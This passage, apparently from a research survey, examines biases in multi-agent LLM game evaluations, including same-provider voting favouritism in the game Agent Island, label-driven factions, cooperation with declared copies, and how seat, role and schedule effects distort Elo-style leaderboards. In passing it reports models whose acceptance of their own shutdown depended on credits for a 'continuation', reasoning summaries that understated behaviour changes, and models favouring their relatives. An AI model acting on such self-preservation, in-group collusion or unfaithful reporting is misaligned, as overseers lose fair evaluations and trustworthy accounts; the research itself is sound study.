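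β was 8.3 points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 11.8, over 3,601 observations, or roughly 1,800 votes. Murphy also estimated β separately for each finalist's provider. The intervals below are approximations derived from the published *p*-values.

| Provider | Extra support from its own models | *p* | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 | 7 to 25, or narrower |
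| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 | −3 to 24 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 | −2 to 17 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 | −2 to 9 |

Only OpenAI's estimate is clearly different from zero. The intervals for the other three providers overlap so much that ranking them means little. Google's models may favour each other as strongly as OpenAI's do, or not at all. Anthropic's estimate is low but still compatible with a preference of nine points.

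The pooled figure also needs care because the voters counted as outsiders include those who share a provider with the rival finalist. Suppose two equally good finalists face a jury of five, each finalist shares a provider with one juror, and each of those two jurors backs their own provider's finalist 57% of the time. The four jurors who don't share a given finalist's provider then support that finalist 48.25% of the time on average, because one of them favours the rival. The regression would show a gap of 8.75 points, although each same-provider juror moved only 7 points from neutral.

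A second problem is that all of a company's models share one α, even though OpenAI's models range from first to 47th in Murphy's ranking. An OpenAI finalist that outlasted several other OpenAI models is probably one of the strong ones, which any jury might prefer, and those same games supply the most same-provider votes. Votes for a stronger finalist could therefore look like favouritism. Giving each finalist in each game its own α would solve this by comparing jurors who heard the same two pitches.

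### What carries the effect when names are hidden

If the preference is real, something other than the name must cause it. Jurors may respond to a familiar writing style, which is one explanation for self-preference in judges. Related models may also favour the same arguments, so that a finalist who stresses consistent voting rules persuades related jurors however it phrases the point. Or jurors may be rewarding an ally from earlier in the game.

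In one published game, two players criticised "disclosure-policing" in their public pitches. They had a pact not to vote for each other and, according to one of them, had agreed on a voting criterion. A third player pointed out the matching phrases, called them coordination, and was then voted out with three of the five votes. Similar wording can therefore come from an earlier conversation, and it can arouse suspicion as well as trust. This makes the effect of style hard to isolate, so a test of it should use text that a finalist wrote before speaking with the voter.

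The logs record who spoke with whom, so a researcher could split the final votes by whether the juror and the finalist had ever talked privately. If the same-provider gap appears only among pairs that had talked, alliances probably caused it. Direct alliances aren't needed to explain the gap if it is just as large among pairs that never talked.

An alliance could begin with a preference for a relative's style. Players' choices of conversation partners would help test this. The first choice in each game comes before anyone has written anything, so it should favour relatives no more often than chance. If a preference for relatives appears after the first pitches, something in the text is causing it.

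To separate style from taste, a researcher would need to show the final pitches from the logs to fresh copies of the jurors. These copies have no memory of the game, so alliances can't explain any preference they show. The researcher could then apply the rewriting test suggested for debates to the pitches. A preference that remains after the rewriting probably reflects a shared taste in arguments.

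The reasons jurors give for their votes are a weaker guide. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) compared models' choices towards other agents with the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's published reasoning summaries understated or barely mentioned several changes in its behaviour.

### Partners that get on without a label

Some pairs of related models do better together without any sign of favouritism. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models and two Gemini models bargain with one another. Except for GPT-4o mini, the models generally reached a deal more often with a partner from their own series. GPT-4o did so in four of five markets, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash did so in all five.

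A seller that agrees easily can't alone explain this pattern, because it would raise the deal rate for buyers from both series. Oh and colleagues suggest that shared design or training produces compatible negotiating styles. But these are older models, and a deal doesn't necessarily show favouritism, since a buyer can close one by overpaying.

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence for compatibility. They fed the same texts to 23 open models and measured how similarly each pair represented them internally. The pairs then played several games. In one, a player gives its partner a one-word hint and the first letter of a secret word, and the partner guesses the word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. Similarity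 still predicted cooperation after the analysis accounted for differences in performance and size.

Models from the same family were usually more alike, but the least similar pair was two Gemma 3 models, the 4B and the 12B. Sharing a provider is therefore an imperfect sign of compatibility. If models from the same family do understand each other better, an Agent Island juror might vote for a model from its own family because it finds that model's pitch clearer, without recognising the model as one of its family.

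### Visible labels split a group

Showing the labels can make cooperation worse. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open model families into games that the whole group wins or loses together. In Leader Election, at least three quarters of the agents must vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote out one member at a time until only a small group is left, and each removal needs about two thirds of the votes. In each round, every agent sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice.

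The agents saw either no family names, the true names, or names shuffled so that every agent's label was false. For each run, the researchers clustered agents that tended to adopt each other's votes and compared the clusters with the families. A score of 0 means the clusters matched the families no better than chance, and 1 means they matched perfectly. The table gives the range over all group sizes, with 50 runs per configuration.

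| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled labels | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents' favouritism followed the labels, regardless of which model was behind them. Colour labels such as teal and coral also produced it, so it doesn't require a company name with a reputation.

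The split slowed the groups and made them fail more often. With true labels, Leader Election took 38% to 46% more rounds and 76% to 86% more generated text. The chance of success fell by 4% with nine agents and by about 15% with 12 or 25. In Exclusion, it fell by 39% with 12 agents. With 25 agents, no labelled group finished Exclusion in time, but only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups did.

Groups of agents then answered graduate science questions by electing a leader, whose answer counted for everyone. Labels reduced the chance of a correct answer by 9% in groups of nine and by 11% in groups of twelve. Some of that drop may come from trouble electing a leader rather than from worse reasoning.

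Del Giudice and colleagues call the split factionalism and compare it to human in-group bias. Another possibility is that the agents use labels to coordinate. In Leader Election, any agent is as good a leader as any other, so the group needs some basis for choosing one. A label may provide that basis, but with three to five labels the group may get stuck between rival candidates. One test would be to label just one agent. If the group then agreed on that agent faster than it agrees on a leader without labels, that would support the coordination explanation.

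In the same study, messages from an agent's own model family were somewhat more predictable to it even without labels, but unlabelled groups formed no factions. Familiar style alone was therefore not enough to make these agents vote together. Agent Island also hides names, but style may matter more there because the speeches are longer, the models are different and the players are competing to win.

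### Playing against a declared copy

A prompt can also tell a model that its opponent is the same model. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this in a 20-round public goods game. Each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it evenly, so contributing a point leaves the giver 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off.

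GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each player's prompt referred to the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the player's own model name. The prompt also included an instruction to put the common good first, an instruction to put the player's own points first, or neither. The table shows how the name changed contributions per round when both players had the same instruction.

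| Model | Study 1, common good | Study 1, own points | Study 2, common good | Study 2, own points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In Study 1, telling players that their opponent was a copy of themselves made those instructed to cooperate less generous and those instructed to be selfish more generous. Long and Teplica suspect that the models reasoned about facing an equally capable opponent. But cooperative players probably start near the top of the scale and selfish ones near the bottom, so anything that weakened the instruction's effect would move both groups towards the middle, even if it had nothing to do with identity.

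Study 2 used a reworded prompt that didn't ask for reasons, and it no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. Most effects shrank to less than one point, and several changed direction. The repetition may have mattered, because Sonnet 4 had remarked on the "SEVENTH reminder" in one of the named games. The paper describes the effects as preserved across both studies, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

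In Study 3, four copies of one model played together under the same instruction, so the claim that they were playing with copies of themselves was true. Telling them this raised contributions by up to about 2.5 points for Sonnet 4 under the cooperative instruction and for Qwen3 under the selfish one. It lowered Llama 4's contributions under the selfish instruction and did not significantly change GPT-4o's. The direction of the effect depends on the model, the instruction and the wording, so these games don't support a general rule about copies.

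### When favouring a copy makes sense

A model can predict a copy of itself more easily than a stranger, and in some games that is a good reason to treat the copy differently. The clearest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier tests of action labels. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) analyses this game by assuming that if one player changes its choice, the other changes in the same way with probability *b*.

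Suppose both are cooperating, for 2 points each, and one considers defecting. With probability *b* the other defects too and both get 1. Otherwise the defector gets 3. The expected payoff is

*b* · 1 + (1 − *b*) · 3 = 3 − 2*b*

which is below the 2 points from cooperating whenever *b* is greater than one half. With an exact copy, *b* is close to 1 and cooperation clearly wins. With an independent opponent, *b* is 0 and defection wins.

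Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. It is valid under *evidential decision theory*, because one's own choice is evidence about the copy's, but not under *causal decision theory*, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to do so. Kundu and colleagues study how models behave and leave this question open.

Nine models were told that the other player's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to their own. Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they began cooperating fully between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, and never at 100%. Each figure is based on only ten samples.

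Most of these models therefore respond to similarity roughly as the theory recommends, but several do so even when the similarity is meaningless. In one version, the researchers told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and Gemini and Claude still cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B largely ignored such scores, though when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in about 67%. Here the preference for a similar player is a bias, because random results don't help predict what the other player will do.

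Models also overestimate how alike they are. On a very hard exam, their answers seldom matched. When given a similarity score based on those matches, they earned 1.02 points on average, close to the 1 point from mutual defection. When they instead judged the similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, they rated it as high and earned 1.62 points. The error raised their scores because both sides made it, but a player that recognised the error could have defected against a cooperating opponent and earned 3 points.

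Predictability helps only if the game rewards matching choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the prompt rewarded two copies of a model for matching, they gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of humans. When it rewarded different answers, they still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans. A model should therefore prefer a copy of itself as a partner for the first task and a different model for the second. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on the results.

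Perrault and Wilder tried to distinguish favouring copies because it is useful from favouring them out of loyalty. In their simulation, each model earns credits to pay its running costs and chooses between packages that also affect another agent. They called that agent either the model's "continuation" or its "fork" in the prompt, and explained both terms identically, as an agent that duplicates the model's entire context. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its continuation received 10,000 credits, but almost never if a fork did. Because only the word changed, the other agent's predictability can't explain the difference.

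In another version, the models were told that they would be scored on their average credits over many runs, which makes cooperating with copies profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less generous and did not favour copies. Claude Fable 5.1, which had treated nearly all agents as generously as itself, now valued credits for its continuation or fork more than credits for others.

A similar reason could apply during the elimination rounds of Agent Island, where a player benefits from an ally whose vote it can predict. It can't explain the final vote, because the jurors have already been eliminated and their own results don't depend on who wins. A juror may still have a good reason for its vote if it is keeping a promise to a former ally, but a juror that prefers the pitch of a player from its own model or provider because it sounds familiar is showing a bias.

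## How the biases distort comparisons between models

A leaderboard reduces thousands of games to one rating per model. If a model won some of its games because of a good seat, a related juror or an easy role, those wins still raise its rating, and the leaderboard doesn't show by how much.

### How wins become ratings

The usual method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model that gives each player *i* a skill *s*(*i*) and predicts results from the difference between two skills:

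Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)))

The Bradley-Terry model is named after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, but *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces it back to at least 1929. The formula is simpler in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The log-odds that *i* beats *j* are the difference between their scores, *s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*).

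Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same skills on a different scale. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, gives the conversion as 1500 + (400 / ln 10) · *s*, or about 174 Elo points per unit of log-odds. A player that wins a share *w* of its games against another is therefore ahead by

400 · log₁₀[*w* / (1 − *w*)]

Elo points, which is 70 points for a 60% win rate and 191 for 75%.

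Only differences between ratings are meaningful. For chess in Kaggle Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model's rating to 0. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) centres ratings on 1500 within each group of models it compares, so a rating of 1600 is 100 points above that group's average.

For games with many players and one winner, the extension is the *Plackett–Luce model*. Murphy uses it to rank the models in Agent Island, the *Survivor*-style game in which eliminated players choose the winner. Each model has a positive skill λ, and its chance of winning a game is its share of all the skill at the table:

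Pr(*i* wins) = λ(*i*) / Σ λ(*j*), summed over all players *j* in the game

With two players this is the Bradley–Terry model, with λ = e^*s*. GPT-5.5 has an estimated λ of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 has 3.10, so GPT-5.5 should win about 1.8 times as often as GPT-5.2 in games that include both. Stronger opponents would lower both models' chances of winning but wouldn't change that ratio. For games with several players, *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* instead converts the final placings into pairwise wins, counting a tie as half a win for each player, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to those.

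In their basic form, both models assume that a player's skill is the same whatever its seat or role and whoever else is playing.

### An uneven schedule

Suppose two equally good models play 100 games in which the first mover wins 60% of the time. If one of them moves first in 70 games, it can expect to win

70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54

of them. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores move order interprets this as a lead of about 28 Elo points. In general, if a model moves first in a share *f* of its games against an equal and the first mover wins with probability *p*, its expected win rate is

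½ + (2*f* − 1)(*p* − ½)

The error disappears if either factor is zero, which means that an even schedule is enough even when the seats are very unequal.

The size of the false lead also depends on the game. Using 24,888 games from the US Chess Open, Glickman estimated that White wins 54.5% of decisive games between equal players of average strength. The same 70–30 split would then create a false lead of about 13 Elo points. In two-player UNO, where Romano Martinez and Roberts measured a win rate of 48.96% for the second seat, the false lead would be about 3 Elo points.

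Playing more games on the same schedule makes the problem worse in one respect, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. For the example with a 60% first-mover advantage:

| Games played | Expected false lead | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 points | about ±67 |
| 1,000 | 28 points | about ±21 |
| 10,000 | 28 points | about ±7 |

After 100 games, a careful reader would dismiss the lead as noise. From about 600 games on, it would usually look statistically significant.

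Judged contests can have uneven schedules too. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed MT-Bench, a 2023 set of judged comparisons between models. Claude v1's answers appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA 13B's appeared first far more often than second. If the judging favoured the second position, as the paper reports, this schedule helped Claude and hurt LLaMA.

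The estimated position effect is −0.165 in log-odds, so the second of two equally good answers would win 54% of the verdicts. The paper describes the bias as confirmed, but its published 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign may be a misprint, because an interval centred on the estimate would end near −0.077.

### A first-move bonus that differs between models

An even schedule removes the edge that every first mover gets. It doesn't remove an edge that belongs to one model. Let *s* be a model's skill when it moves second and *g* its own bonus for moving first. The log-odds that model *i* beats model *j* are then

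*i* moves first: *s*(*i*) + *g*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)

*j* moves first: *s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*) − *g*(*j*)

A balanced schedule gives both cases equal weight, so it estimates their average:

[*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)] + ½ [*g*(*i*) − *g*(*j*)]

This is the difference in skill plus half the difference in bonuses. Whatever part of the bonus both models share cancels out.

For example, take two models with the same *s*, one with a bonus of 0.8 and the other with none. The first wins 69% of its games when it moves first and 50% when it moves second. Averaging the two log-odds puts it 0.4 ahead, or about 69 Elo points. Pooling the wins before converting them gives 67, because the conversion isn't linear.

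The strategy games of Yuan and colleagues show that averaging over move order can hide a change in which model is ahead. Against the same three opponents, Gemini 2 Flash did better when it moved first and Qwen-Max did better when it moved second. Converting their win rates to Elo puts Gemini roughly 155 points ahead when both move first and 87 points behind when both move second. A balanced schedule yields only the average, a 34-point lead for Gemini that doesn't match the result in either position.

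Whether this bonus is a bias depends partly on where it comes from, which a record of wins doesn't show. In chess, exploiting the first move is a skill. Glickman's estimates imply that White's share of decisive games rises from 54.5% between average players to 55.4% between strong ones, which fits the idea that strong players get more out of the same advantage, but the evidence for that rise is weak because its 95% interval starts at zero. A language model likewise deserves credit for planning a better attack when it has the initiative, but not for a bonus that comes from the order in which a judge read the answers.

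The right rating also depends on its purpose. If it is meant to predict the result of another balanced tournament, it should include half the bonus for moving first. If a company wants an agent that will always respond to a seller's opening offer, only the results from moving second matter, and the model at the top of the leaderboard may be the wrong choice.

Skill has no single definition here. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a version that treats each team as two competitors, one at home and one away, each with its own strength. If we define a model's skill as the average of its two strengths, a balanced schedule measures it correctly by definition. According to the same paper, a single home advantage for all teams often seems to fit only because there are too few games to show otherwise.

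*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) shows little sign that seats favour particular models. The researchers had ten models play 22 social games in shuffled seats, then rated each model separately on its early and late seats. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. Splitting the games by the order in which they were dealt, which should make no difference, gave a correlation of 0.88. Seats therefore changed the ranking no more than an arbitrary split did. However, these ratings combine many games, so a seat effect in one game could cancel an opposite effect in another.

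### Who else is in the game

The favouritism in Agent Island shows how a model's chances can depend on the company it plays in. Imagine a final in which two equally good finalists face five jurors. If each juror is equally likely to choose either, each finalist wins half the time. Now let two of the jurors be related to one finalist and lean towards it by 8.3 percentage points, the average that Murphy estimated. They vote for it with probability 0.583, and its chance of getting at least three votes rises to

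0.174 × 0.125 + 0.486 × 0.5 + 0.340 × 0.875 = 0.56

The first number in each product is the chance that neither, one or both of the related jurors vote for the finalist. The second is the chance that the other three jurors cast the votes it still needs. In a two-player rating, a 56% win rate would look like a lead of about 43 Elo points.

The 56% in this illustration is an upper estimate, because part of the 8.3-point gap comes from jurors who lean towards a related rival. If the true lean were 7 points, the finalist would win about 55% of the time.

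Even a shift this small undermines the ranking model. Under Plackett–Luce, the ratio of two models' chances is the same in every game. But if related jurors help, a GPT model's chances against a Claude model rise with the number of other seats held by GPT models rather than Claude models, so no single λ can describe every table. Murphy acknowledges that the voting result calls the scoring into question, and lists the missing "matchup effects" among the study's limitations.

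Drawing players at random doesn't solve this, because companies entered different numbers of models. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 models, and Mistral AI had only one, which could never have a related juror. If the program had drawn all models equally often, an OpenAI finalist facing a rival from another company would have had about one related juror on average. With the 15.7-point preference that Murphy estimated for OpenAI's models, one such juror would also raise the chance of winning against an equally strong rival from 50% to about 56%, or 12% more wins.

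GPT-5.4 is in fourth place with a λ of 2.52, 22% higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7 in fifth. Favouritism in the final could account for roughly half of that gap, but both estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain all of it. Favouritism can't explain why GPT-5.5 is so far ahead of GPT-5.2, because both are OpenAI models.

The mix of opponents can distort a ranking even without favouritism. In Game Arena's poker tournament, Grok 4 finished third of ten by average winnings, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's high winnings to large margins in favourable pairings like this one. Without such opponents, it might rank lower.

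Unreliable opponents can have a similar effect. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a 944-agent competition that included a six-player game called Secret Mafia. In that game, the top-ranked agent in the small-model division made an error, such as an illegal move, in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made at least one error in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. *MINDGAMES* concludes that rankings in this game mostly reflect how well agents survive other agents' mistakes. A highly ranked agent could therefore still lose to opponents that follow the rules.

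He and colleagues tested more directly whether ratings depend on the opposition. They grouped each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker ones, then compared its win rate against each group with the rate its Elo rating predicted. The two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. The ratings came from the same games, which makes a close match more likely. Grouping opponents by strength also can't show whether a model does better among its relatives, so the result doesn't contradict Murphy's.

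### Roles and teams

In games such as Werewolf, players belong to hidden teams with different goals, and one side often has the easier task. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) studied a game similar to SpyGame and found that the civilians won two thirds of games against undercover agents of equal skill. That is an advantage of about 120 Elo points, far more than moving first gives in chess.

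Random role assignment is fair over many games, but in a short run a model can draw the stronger side more often by chance. In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are Werewolves, so a model should be a Werewolf in about 25 of 100 games, usually between 17 and 33. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats under the standard rules, the villagers won 73.4% of games. If two models of that strength each played 100 games, one with 17 Werewolf roles and the other with 33, their expected win rates would be 65.4% and 58.0%.

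Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then changed the rules. For instance, the Doctor could no longer protect itself or the same player twice in a row, and a tied vote no longer eliminated anyone. The villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%, which would reduce the gap between the lucky and unlucky model from 7.5 points to about 2.

The two sides also test different abilities, which is a more lasting problem. In Resistance, a game in which hidden Spies try to sabotage missions, He and colleagues rated each side separately.

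| Model | Rating as Resistance | Rating as Spy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1296 | 1076 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 603 | 1050 |

GPT-5 mini leads by 693 points when it plays for the Resistance and by 26 when it plays as a Spy. Its overall lead could be anywhere between those figures, depending on how much weight each role gets. It does so well for the Resistance because it often keeps Spies off the teams it proposes, a skill that doesn't help it as a Spy.

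Similarly, one team in the MINDGAMES competition raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as a member of the Mafia, which had less room to improve, stayed between 88% and 96%. Agents of all kinds tended to do better as Mafia in that game, whereas no role had a consistent advantage in the word game Codenames.

When each seat on a team may hold a different model, a model's results also depend on its teammates. A model that plays the detective well still loses if the other villagers ignore it, and all of them are recorded as losing. He and colleagues avoid this by filling every seat on a team with the same model, but their ratings measure how well a model works with copies of itself, which may not carry over to mixed teams.

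### Rankings before and after a correction

Few published leaderboards show whether a correction changed their order. The clearest example is the reanalysis of MT-Bench by Katoch and colleagues, who fitted one statistical model that ignored the judges' biases and another that included terms for position, answer length and a judge's preference for models from its own provider. The two resulting rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered roughly one pair of models in ten differently. Both used the same comparisons, so the correction caused the difference.

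Whether the corrected ranking is better is less certain. The GPT-4 judge's estimated preference for its own provider's models is large, at 0.411 in log-odds or about 71 Elo points, but it has no published uncertainty interval. The paper reports that models affiliated with a provider moved up the most after the correction. Removing an unfair bonus should have moved the favoured models down, and the paper doesn't explain why the opposite happened.

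In Game Arena's Werewolf tournament, taking account of roles did not change the ranking of the eight models. A rating that assesses each role separately put them in the same order as ordinary Elo ratings and two voting methods did. This is to be expected after 31,472 games. With eight models sharing eight seats, each model was assigned a role about 31,000 times on average, so luck in the assignment would typically change its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point under the revised rules.

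Correcting for bias matters most when the leading models are close. In the peer ranking of GPT-4o and Claude models described earlier, removing self-votes changed the winner in mathematics but did not change the order on the other two tests. He and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini ranked first and GPT-4o second whichever half of the seats or games they used.

### What more games can fix

*Random error* changes from one run of a tournament to the next and averages out over many runs. Playing 100 times as many games makes it about ten times smaller. A *bias* pushes every run in the same direction, so playing more games gives a more precise measurement of it but doesn't reduce it.

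Random error can still mislead systematically once results are ranked. If ten equally good models play 100 games each, the luckiest will win about 58% on average and appear 54 Elo points better than it is. After 10,000 games each, the overestimate shrinks to about 5 points. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues call this the leaderboard winner's curse in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). When they allowed for chance on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of programming tasks, 13 of 173 models shared the top tier.

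Agent Island ranks some models on very few games. GPT-5.2 Pro is seventh after only five games, and the 95% interval for its skill runs from 0.37 to 4.67. GPT-5.4 Pro played once and lost, but is still 20th of 49 because the statistical method starts every model at an average skill of 1 and a single loss barely changes that.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, also become rarer with more games, which makes the models easier to rank. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 Werewolf games, they found about two cycles per sample. When each sample was as large as the full tournament, they found about one cycle per 21 samples.

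Of the distortions in this section, only luck in assigning seats and roles shrinks as models play more games. The effect of an uneven schedule shrinks if each game's first mover is drawn at random, but not if the same model keeps getting the better seat. A model's own first-move bonus stays in its rating however many games it plays. Help from related models also stays, as long as the mix of players remains the same. When a company adds or withdraws models, its other models' ratings can change even though they play no differently. Playing more games also can't settle how much each role should count.

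Katoch and colleagues simulated 30 models whose true order they knew. When the schedule was uneven, rankings based on simple win rates and average scores stopped improving well short of the true order, even with the largest samples they tried.

A judge with little overall bias can still give verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. In the study of scoring rubrics by Xu and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B had the smallest position bias of the judges, yet using one fixed order instead of averaging over balanced orders changed its top-ranked answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. If those changes go in different directions, they largely cancel in a leaderboard built on thousands of prompts, but they may still affect a user whose system asks the judge once and acts on the verdict.

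## Balanced schedules and statistical corrections

An organiser can correct for a seat advantage before the games, by giving each model each seat equally often, or afterwards, by estimating the advantage and subtracting it from the results. Balancing the seats is safer because it works even if nobody knows how large the advantage is. Subtraction helps when the games are already over or when a balanced schedule would require too many of them.

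### Random draws and rotation

The simplest schedule assigns seats at random before every game, but in a short run one model can still start noticeably more often than the other. If two equally strong models play 40 games and a coin flip decides who starts, each will usually start between 14 and 26 times. If the first mover wins 60% of the time, a model that starts 26 times has an expected win rate of 53%, which gives it a false lead of about 21 Elo points. Over 4,000 games, an equally unlikely imbalance would create a false lead of about 2 points.

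*Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) proves that the usual margin of error already covers luck from the random steps that set a player's chance of winning. However many of these steps there are, each game is still a single win or loss with the same overall probability. The proof assumes that games are independent and draws are rare.

Rotation removes the luck by giving every model every seat equally often. With *n* players this takes *n* games if everyone moves along one seat each time. But that simple rotation doesn't balance the neighbours. If four players keep the order 1-2-3-4 and only the starting point moves, Player 2 directly follows Player 1 in three games out of four and never follows Player 3. This matters in UNO, where penalty cards hit the next player. Four better-chosen speaking orders avoid the problem in a game like SpyGame:

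1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1, 4-1-3-2

Each player now speaks once in each turn and directly follows each of the others once. Covering every possible order is practical only for very small groups, as these counts show for one fixed line-up.

| Players | Games to give every player every seat | Games to cover every order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 720 |
| 8 | 8 | 40,320 |

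Roles multiply the number of games a balanced schedule needs. In the four-player word game, it takes 16 games for each player to be the spy once in each speaking turn. In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, eight different models can share the roles in 840 ways, so pairing each of these with eight rotations of the speaking order takes 6,720 games. A sensible compromise is to rotate the features most likely to matter, such as role and speaking turn, and randomize everything else, including the order of names on each ballot.

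Rotating seats won't help if related models favour one another, as some appear to do in Agent Island. Allowing at most one model per company in each game would help, but an eight-seat game would then need models from eight companies.

### Chess and Werewolf in Game Arena

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe a chess tournament in which each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. The 11 models form 55 pairs and play 2,200 games in total. The even split removes the advantage of playing White that both models share, but 40 games still leave a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points on the win rate of an evenly matched pair. Noise is therefore a bigger problem than colour for any single pair, since White's edge among average human players is only 4.5 points.

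Repetition is another problem, because the models nearly always opened with the Sicilian Defence. A second version of the tournament started each game from one of 20 popular openings, with enough games for every pair to play each opening once from each side. The ranking changed little, although the two leaders, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, swapped places. They were 28 Elo points apart in the ordinary version and 10 in the second, well within the margin of error.

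Werewolf is harder to balance because its eight players speak and vote in turn. The official rules rotate the first speaker and first voter each round. The table breaks down the rule changes described earlier, with 500 games per row.

| First speaker and voter | Other change from the row above | Villagers' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 73.4% |
| Random | Doctor can't protect itself | 72.4% |
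| Fixed | Tied votes eliminate nobody | 60.6% |
| Rotating | Doctor can't protect the same player twice in a row | 56.7% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of rotating the speaking order, because both steps that changed the order also changed another rule. The last drop, 3.9 points, is smaller than its margin of error of about 6 points. The villagers' win rate is also the wrong measure, because any suspicion of the first speaker could hurt either team. A direct test would keep all the other rules fixed and count how often the group votes out the first speaker.

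Rotating who speaks first would not remove such a suspicion. It would only spread the harm evenly across players, and one game is too short even for that. Unless the Doctor saves someone or a vote is tied, a game lasts two or three days, so at most three of the eight players open the discussion. The starting seat therefore has to vary between games as well.

### Playing the same deal twice

Rotation balances the seats, but one player may still get better cards. A *mirrored game* addresses this by replaying the game with the same cards or random seed after the players swap seats, so each player gets both the good hand and the bad one.

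Suppose two equal players meet deals that give the first seat either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning, equally often. The *variance* measures how widely results scatter around their average, and the number of games needed for a given precision is proportional to it. Over two games with separate deals, each player has an overall chance of 50% in each, so the variance of its number of wins is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50

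If the second game instead mirrors the first, a player with a 90% chance in one game has a 10% chance in the other. It expects exactly one win from every pair, whatever the deal, and only the luck within each game remains:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

At that rate, 360 mirrored games are as informative as 1,000 ordinary ones. The general formula in Goodman and colleagues is twice the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first seat's chance of winning a given deal. Mirroring therefore doesn't reduce the number of games needed when every deal is fair, and reduces it most when the cards nearly decide the game.

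Mirroring reduces variance only slightly in most games. For each game, Goodman and colleagues put a tree-search program in every seat and ran 1,000 plays on each of 200 random seeds. They then estimated the variance per game with and without mirroring.

| Game | Ordinary | Mirrored | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.249 | 0.113 | 55% |
| Sushi Go | 0.249 | 0.204 | 18% |
| Hearts | 0.222 | 0.196 | 12% |
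| Dominion | 0.249 | 0.243 | 2% |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0% |

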